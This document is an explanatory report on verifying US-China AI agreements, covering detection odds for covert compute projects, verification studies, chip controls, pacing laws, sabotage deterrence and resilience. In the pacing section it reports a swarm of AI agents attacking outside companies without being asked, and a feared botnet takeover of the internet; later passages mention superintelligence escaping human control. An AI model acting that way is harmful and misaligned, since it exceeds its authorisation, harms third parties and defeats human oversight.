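Staff can report any kind of violation, including those that monitoring power use would miss. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews the methods most ready for use, but think their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are.

If each person who knows about a project has a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it, the chance that someone reports it in a given year is about 10% with 100 people and 63% with 1,000. But 0.1% could be far too high, because a state that restricts travel and punishes informants can keep even a very large project secret. At that rate, the 60,000 people in the Soviet biological weapons programme would have produced about 60 informants a year, yet the first senior defector reached the West only after about 16 years.

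Hidden computing still requires some outsiders. Parshall estimates that the 131 small sites would need one or two full-time technicians to keep the equipment running, and electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice something unusual. Intelligence agencies can look for such people without asking the suspected government for access. But their findings are harder to use in an agreement, because other countries can't easily check them.

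Interviews also put the people being questioned at risk. Baker and colleagues say better lie detection might make interviews more reliable, but warn that governments could abuse it.

### Four studies of how to combine the methods

Four studies consider how governments could combine these methods. Scher and Thiergart's report is dated November 2024 and was released more widely in June 2025. Baker and colleagues published their study in July 2025, and *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, came out the same month. On November 24, 2026, five days after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues).

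Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Three are technical: security features in chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Each layer, if fully built, could verify an agreement by itself, so one could fail without ruining the rest. Harack and colleagues rely more on special hardware installed in data centres, and on a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where sensitive models can be tested without being exposed. Scher and Thiergart put more weight on physical access, which they think can often make up for missing technology.

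The studies cover sites of very different sizes. Baker and colleagues look only at projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Harack and colleagues assume that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and Scher and Thiergart also think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. MIRI's treaty would regulate clusters of 16 chips, so Baker and colleagues' conclusions offer it little support.

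All four papers are cautious about present technology. Harack and colleagues think rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. For AI weapons, they expect verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". Baker and colleagues think informants and intelligence could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that states could probably evade the technical layers until research advances. Shih and colleagues divide the field into methods based on oversight, on proofs and on infrastructure. They don't say when any of these will be ready, and call for more testing and for talks with officials and industry.

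Scher and Thiergart sound more hopeful, since they think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do it very soon. They differ from Harack and colleagues mostly over secrecy. Scher and Thiergart would let inspectors in straight away, whereas Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use the same data centres, so they look for methods that protect secrets, which take longer to build. Verification could therefore come early only if governments were frightened enough to open their data centres.

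The studies' agreement would be stronger evidence if four separate teams had written them. Miles Brundage helped write both July 2025 reports, and Scher contributed to the Oxford one and to MIRI's draft treaty.

### Time, cost and the trials of 2026

Published estimates of how long verification technology would take to develop range from about one year to five. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure processor in under two years and then attach it to existing chips. Alexander, a supporter of the monitoring technology in Plan A who has recommended grants to organisations building it, estimates that it would take one to two years. If governments waited for a crisis before starting, they would have to verify an agreement about much stronger models. At the current pace, the tasks that models can complete would become 64 times as long in two years.

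The cost of checking compliance looks small next to what companies spend on AI. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising Plan A, put the initial hardware at single-digit billions of dollars and later costs at 0.1% to 1% of the cost of each new data centre. For Huawei's $6.4 billion site at Horinger, that would be between $6 million and $64 million. These figures exclude the commercial cost of letting a rival's inspectors in, which nobody has estimated well.

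Engineers began testing some of this equipment in 2026. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes two projects. Amodo is building a pilot that uses network taps to record work on a rack of Nvidia H200s and then reruns part of that work. Lucid Computing, a start-up, is testing its methods on racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded team tries to defeat them, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures.

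Amodo is a developer describing its own work in progress, and it reports no results yet. The tests also involve racks, while a frontier data centre may hold hundreds of thousands of chips. But Lucid's arrangement is a good one, because neither the US nor the Chinese government would trust equipment that only its maker had attacked.

In August 2026 IFP recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Neither government has announced a joint trial of such measures. Amodo points to a Cold War model for such a trial, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The measurements helped the two countries agree on how to verify a 1974 treaty limiting underground tests, which they had signed but not yet ratified.

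### The chance of catching a covert project

Published estimates seldom give the yearly chance that other governments would discover a covert project, but the AI Futures Project has estimated how many chips China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* puts the amount at 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence, assuming that China starts a year before the deal and both sides act competently. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, not allowing for later discovery. The group stresses that its members had different intuitions and that the estimate is very uncertain.

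With 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a hidden project could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about 19 days. The group is less worried than this suggests, because monitored projects would have far more chips and would stay ahead. According to Alexander, the group calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That reasoning depends on monitored AI continuing to improve, as Plan A allows. Under a halt like MIRI's, monitored projects would stop improving, and a hidden project could overtake them much more easily.

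Several weak methods can add up to a strong one. If the methods work independently and their chances of discovering a project are p₁, p₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Suppose satellites, power records, chip inventories, informants and intelligence each have a 20% chance per year of detecting a violation. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one method detects it within a year is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The 20% is made up, but the calculation shows why Baker and colleagues want layers of verification that don't depend on each other.

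In practice the methods would probably fail together. A government that is good at secrecy will be good at it in several ways at once. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the project is well hidden, in which case each method has only a 5% chance per year, and a 50% chance that it is careless, in which case each has 35%. The average is still 20%, but the combined chance is lower:

| Time | Independent methods | Methods that fail together |
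|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 67% | 56% |
| 3 years | 96% | 77% |
| 5 years | more than 99% | 86% |

Independent and correlated methods differ most, in relative terms, in the share of projects they miss. After five years, independent methods would miss fewer than one project in 200, while correlated methods would miss about one in seven, and nearly all of those would be well hidden. More satellites would do little to find them, but a different kind of method, such as an informant inside the project, might work.

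The chance of discovery also depends on how long a project lasts. If discovery is equally likely at any moment, a 67% chance per year is only a 6% chance in any 19 days. Governments would have longer than 19 days to notice, since someone must first gather the chips, house them and supply them with power. A project that uses an existing building and existing chips gives less warning than one that needs a new data centre.

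### Research that needs few chips

Nearly all the technical methods detect large amounts of computing, so they would miss a researcher who finds a better training method on a few dozen chips. Scher and Thiergart list better algorithms and distributed training among the main difficulties for verification. Inspectors could learn of such research mainly from the people doing it, so detection would again depend on informants, with all the same uncertainty.

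AI models that do research make compliance harder to check, because a data centre whose models are designing new algorithms can look much like one whose models are answering customers. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to know what users ask and what the models reply. Scher and Thiergart think monitoring all inference is critical to many agreements but difficult, because inspectors would have to know about every copy of a model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that site closely. This could work for closed models, but not for open-weight ones, whose weights have already been released.

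### Acting on what inspectors find

Detection deters a state only if a response is likely to follow. In the earlier example of a member of MIRI's coalition considering a covert project, deterring the member required a 67% chance that the project would be stopped. Five independent detection methods just reach that figure if the coalition always acts on what it finds. If it acts against a nuclear power only 30% of the time, the chance of stopping the project falls to 20%. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately end their analysis at detection and don't specify what response would deter a violation.

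Evidence is also rarely conclusive. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a country has a covert project, and that monitoring raises an alarm 67% of the time if it does and 5% of the time if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, an alarm raises the chance of a project only to

(0.10 × 0.67) / (0.10 × 0.67 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 60%

Few governments would want to bomb a data centre on those odds, though they might reasonably demand an inspection. If inspectors then found nothing, the accusers would have to decide whether the country was innocent or the search had missed something. The United States faced that choice over Iraq in 2003 and wrongly concluded that inspectors had missed hidden weapons.

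The kind of evidence behind an accusation affects whether other countries will support a response. A government that relies on a spy may be unable to explain how it knows about a violation without endangering the spy. If two governments agree beforehand on how to rerun a calculation, each can repeat the test and see for itself if the results don't match.

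## What rival schools of policy conclude

Governments can't yet count on finding a hidden AI project, and they might not act if they found one. People who accept both points still recommend very different policies: tighter chip controls, separate safety work in each country, legal limits on the pace of development, threats of sabotage, or better defences against whatever controls fail to stop. Many would combine two or three of these.

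### Negotiating from a longer lead

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, expects no useful AI agreement with China until China is much further behind. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before Trump's visit to Beijing, he says he thinks China's leaders worry more about losing the AI race than about a terrorist with an AI-designed biological weapon, though he accepts that such a terrorist would threaten both countries. By his account, Chinese diplomats spent the 2024 talks in Geneva complaining about chip controls. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline.

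McGuire sees three ways to change China's position. The United States could relax its chip controls and hope for goodwill, or wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis. He prefers the third, which is to tighten the controls until China wants limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own. He estimates that China is eight months behind and thinks that closing the loopholes for buying, renting and smuggling chips could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months, "an eternity in AI development". China would then gain from even modest restraints on American models, and would fear that superior American AI could catch it cheating.

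McGuire also writes that any agreement reached now would be "impossible to verify", so the longer lead in this plan helps only if better American models make cheating much easier to detect. They might, but nobody has shown it. The United States would also have less reason to restrain itself once it was two years ahead of a rival with, in McGuire's words, "little leverage", and a president could keep the lead and skip the agreement.

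Other critics question what the lead would achieve. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when wars also depend on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. He also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. Katzke and Futerman's answer was that a rival might attack before the advantage became decisive. If Bauschard is right that small leads matter little, though, China catching up would also be less dangerous, and the United States could take more risks to reach an agreement.

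McGuire's main defence is that the alternatives are worse. He argues that relaxing the controls "gambles the United States' security on China's goodwill", and that waiting for a crisis gambles on a disaster. He regards the loopholes as policy choices that Washington can reverse, which fits the finding that China obtained much of its American computing power legally. Xi still met Trump three days after Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, but the tighter rules didn't lead China to offer to accept limits.

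### Each country making its own AI safer

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment also thinks binding agreements are probably out of reach for now, but he wouldn't wait for a longer lead before cooperating. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), he proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each government reduces the risks of its own models for its own security, "regardless of what the other does". Talks between them would spread good testing methods and give each side some idea of what the other is doing. Without that information, he argues, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety altogether.

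Some safety methods also make models more capable, so officials would have to choose what to share. Sheehan thinks Americans would want even an adversary to adopt a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, for example. His colleague Scott Singer suggests comparing how each side organises red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Singer proposes withholding the specific methods for extracting sensitive data from models. He thinks China is now a better partner for this than it was in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the results resembled Anthropic's.

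Parallel action needs no enforcement because each government does only what already serves its interests, but this also limits what it can achieve. In a hypothetical example, a government counts a disaster caused by its own models as a loss of 1,000. A new test that lowers the chance of disaster by half a percentage point is worth 5 to that government, so it will require the test if the drawbacks amount to less than 5. A six-month delay might lower the chance by two points, which is worth 20, but the government won't delay if it thinks giving its rival six months would be a loss of 50. Parallel action would get the test adopted but not the delay, and a determined government could use the test and keep racing.

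Sheehan concedes that his approach "might well prove insufficient", in which case governments would have to adapt quickly. He doesn't ask American officials to believe Chinese promises, but he thinks detailed discussion usually reveals whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk, which is useful evidence of what it might do. He accepts that this is better evidence of competence than of intentions.

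Sheehan and Singer share McGuire's worry that China would use safety talks to get chips, and both reject any trade of chips for safety promises. Sheehan argues that safety work done as a "half-hearted concession" to a foreign government wouldn't succeed anyway, because the problem takes sustained effort. Sheehan adds that the United States should walk away if chips are all China wants to discuss.

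### Pacing by law

Supporters of pacing want governments to be able to slow AI development without stopping it. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), but they didn't specify the tools.

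Dario Amodei now favors a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he says he changed his mind because AI was now helping to build its successors and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies without anyone asking them to. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones. He argues that researchers can learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

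Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law for frontier developers. Michael Parekh (2026), who writes a newsletter on the AI industry, summarises its five elements:

- Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally.
- The government or licensed outsiders test models, with power to block both training and release.
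- Outside evaluators work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks.
- Developers wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- Models above certain capability thresholds stay blocked until safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes partly to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls it a first step that could grow. The gap between the two figures fairly indicates how far one company thinks it can go alone, and Amodei concludes that only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

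A law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. If each wait delayed the next American model by the full 60 to 90 days and Chinese developers lost no time, an eight-month lead would disappear after three or four generations of models. The real loss should be smaller, since American companies could continue research with older models, and Chinese developers that learn from American ones would slow down too. Amodei wants tighter export controls alongside the law to protect the lead, so he agrees with McGuire about chips. He calls a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the strongest AI first.

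### Objections to pacing

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders shape the rules to keep out competitors. He argued that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that small companies that adapt many models for business customers could not absorb them (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Sacks also doubts the danger, and in September he told CBS News that safety was up to the developers and that the alarm was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

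Amodei's rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so most of the small models that concern Sacks would be exempt. The cost to the companies covered looks modest. If testing and audits cost $20 million, they would add about 1.3% to the $1.55 billion training run in the earlier example. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about small models that anyone can download and alter. Covering those models would make Sacks's objection much stronger, while exempting them would leave open one of the main ways dangerous capabilities spread.

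Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, distrusts Anthropic for a different reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but notes that Anthropic is winning it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. The record so far supports his concern. The leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, but no new laws had passed by early December. A company's interest in a rule is a reason to examine it closely, but doesn't show that the rule is bad.

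Olle Häggström considers Amodei's offer far too small and, like MIRI, wants to stop instead. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once AI can improve itself, so six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. Even the proposed legal wait would add only 12 to 18 months. That is roughly the extra year or two Amodei says he needs, but it would be enough only if researchers solved the remaining problems in that time.

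Supporters of pacing have to answer Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who said in September that the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the Communist Party has its own reason to cooperate, because an AI system that caused nationwide chaos could threaten its rule. The think tank suspects that Chinese leaders fear a rushed American model more than their own. It proposed five goals for the September talks: an emergency channel, a definition of a "genuine security threat", a working group on pacing, open publication of safety research and a joint statement by the presidents. Trump and Xi agreed to the channel and to further talks, but neither government announced a working group on pacing or defined a threat.

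China's state broadcaster had asked for such a definition in August, along with proof that American rules would bind American companies. On the second point, the Center for American Progress notes that the Trump administration already restricts American models more than Chinese ones. It used export controls to take Anthropic's Fable off the market for weeks, and it exempted Chinese open-weight models from its unpublished "voluntary framework" for releases. Opponents of regulation complain about a similar pattern, in which a government restrains the developers it can reach.

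Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, they suggest preparing for it by agreeing in advance on the level of risk at which companies should move staff and chips from the most dangerous research into safety and defence. They also warn that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide are working on verification. Without better verification, they write, pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing".

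### Deterrence by sabotage

A state can threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects without the rival's consent, which makes the threat attractive against states that refuse treaties. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed this approach in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance is met with preventive sabotage" by its rivals. They think the great powers are already in this position, because big AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt.

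A state would begin by spying on a rival's project. If the project seemed close to giving its owner dominance, the state could secretly corrupt the training run, then attack the power supply or computer networks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to spell out these steps beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also recommend building large data centres away from cities and making projects more transparent to rivals.

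A country knows when a nuclear weapon has hit it, so nuclear deterrence can rely on the threat to retaliate afterwards. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is harder in this respect because a state has to attack before its rival's project succeeds, based on a guess about what the project will become. Jason Ross Arnold describes this problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Spies who count chips and buildings may miss a breakthrough that needs few of either, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance.

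Other governments could also have little time to detect a covert project. Suppose they have a 67% chance per year of detecting one, as in the earlier example with five independent methods. If a project takes three months to go from looking dangerous to being unstoppable, they have only about a 24% chance of detecting it in that period, far below the 67% needed to deter the state considering a covert project in the discussion of MIRI's treaty.

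After detecting a rival's AI project, a state would still have to decide whether to attack it. In 2025, three RAND analysts, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted whether states could agree on where the red line lay and whether sabotage would work without starting a wider conflict. In a hypothetical case, China's leaders count American dominance as a loss of 100 and war as a loss of 1,000, and think that bombing a data centre carries a 5% risk of war. Their expected loss from attacking is 50, so they should attack only if they think the American project has more than a 50% chance of success. They may not be that confident until very late, and American leaders who understand this may continue the project.

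Milder sabotage is less likely to start a war but also easier to recover from. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, and Iran replaced them fairly quickly. An AI developer can keep copies of a model's weights in several places, so an attack on one site might destroy chips and delay work without destroying the model. The threat of sabotage also encourages states to hide and disperse their projects, which makes them harder for everyone to detect.

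Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that a threat can deter without being certain and that governments could draw a clearer line at fully automated AI research, which would probably need a lot of computing power. A line based on what a project does would be easier to defend than one based on whether it seems likely to bring dominance. Inspectors or spies would still have to distinguish such research from ordinary use of AI models.

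### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, would concentrate on resilience. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, because organisations are slow to reorganise around a new tool. They expect that attempts to restrict powerful models to a few trusted owners will fail, since the knowledge and computing power needed to build them keep spreading. Enforcing such limits would, in their view, require intrusive controls and leave society dependent on a few companies. They warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would "make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology".

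One school would put the main protections where attacks arrive. Email filters can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse dangerous sequences, and software firms can use AI to find flaws before criminals do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) adds measures to limit the damage after an attack succeeds.

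Such defences take time to build. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. If hospitals need a year to secure their systems and open models catch up in six months, the hospitals are exposed for the other six. Controls that only delay a capability's spread can therefore help. Resilience and chip controls are less opposed than their supporters often suggest, and Fist and colleagues recommend both.

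Developers can also give the people at risk more time to prepare by holding a model back and warning them. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but cryptographers were alarmed enough to form an emergency review group. They now have a chance to respond before a more practical version appears.

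Narayanan and Kapoor argue that slow adoption by institutions gives society time to adjust to AI at work. But slow adoption also leaves society open to attack, which is a problem for their argument. Warnings don't help if institutions are slow to act on them. Microsoft published a fix for the flaw behind the WannaCry attack in March 2017, two months before the attack began, yet WannaCry still disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Attackers often adopt new tools faster than hospitals do because they have no patients to protect or procurement rules to follow.

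Some harms are also so large that defences have to work every time. If defences stop 90% of attempts and ten groups try, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A bank can recover from a successful attack, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions. People who fear superintelligence add that no filter or software update would contain a system far more capable than its defenders. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such a system would suddenly escape human control, and argue that resilience is worth having even if they are wrong. So far, Britain's findings on how well ordinary security practice works against AI-assisted attacks support their view.

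### The factual disagreements

Much of this dispute depends on facts nobody has yet established, such as how fast capabilities spread when governments try to slow them. Estimates of the current gap between American and Chinese models are fairly similar. McGuire puts it at eight months, and Amodei says it is rarely more than six to 12. Both disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly over whether controls can lengthen it. If the November chip rule and the new defences against distillation work, the gap should grow during 2027. If it stays the same or shrinks while the rules are enforced, the 18-month lead McGuire hopes for will look much less likely.

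People also disagree about how much a lead of months is worth. Amodei told readers that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model was "very substantial" in a race between American companies that are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Its value depends on the speed of progress. Fist and colleagues put the doubling time for software skills at seven months, slower than Anthropic's four:

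| Lead or delay | Advantage if ability doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| 6 weeks | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 90 days | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 6 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

An advantage in task length does not necessarily bring an advantage in war or trade. Bauschard's questions remain open because no country has yet fought a rival whose AI was two years behind its own. If AI can soon improve itself without human help, even a short lead could grow quickly. METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help.

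Whether one violator is enough to defeat an agreement's purpose depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Partial compliance helps against cyberattacks, and Amodei applies the same reasoning to advanced AI because he expects carefully built models to be among the best defences against carelessly built ones. MIRI thinks a single superintelligence that its developer can't control could defeat every defence, in which case careful behaviour by everyone else would only postpone the disaster. Researchers can study today's models for hints, but they have no superintelligence to test.

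McGuire's scepticism about detecting hidden projects is hard to reconcile with the case for MAIM. If China could break an agreement without anyone noticing, the United States couldn't rely on finding a secret Chinese project in time to sabotage it either. Spies might succeed where inspectors fail, but agreed inspections would give them more information. Governments could get better evidence on this without a treaty by having one team hide a cluster of chips inside its own country while another tries to find it using only the information a foreign government would have.
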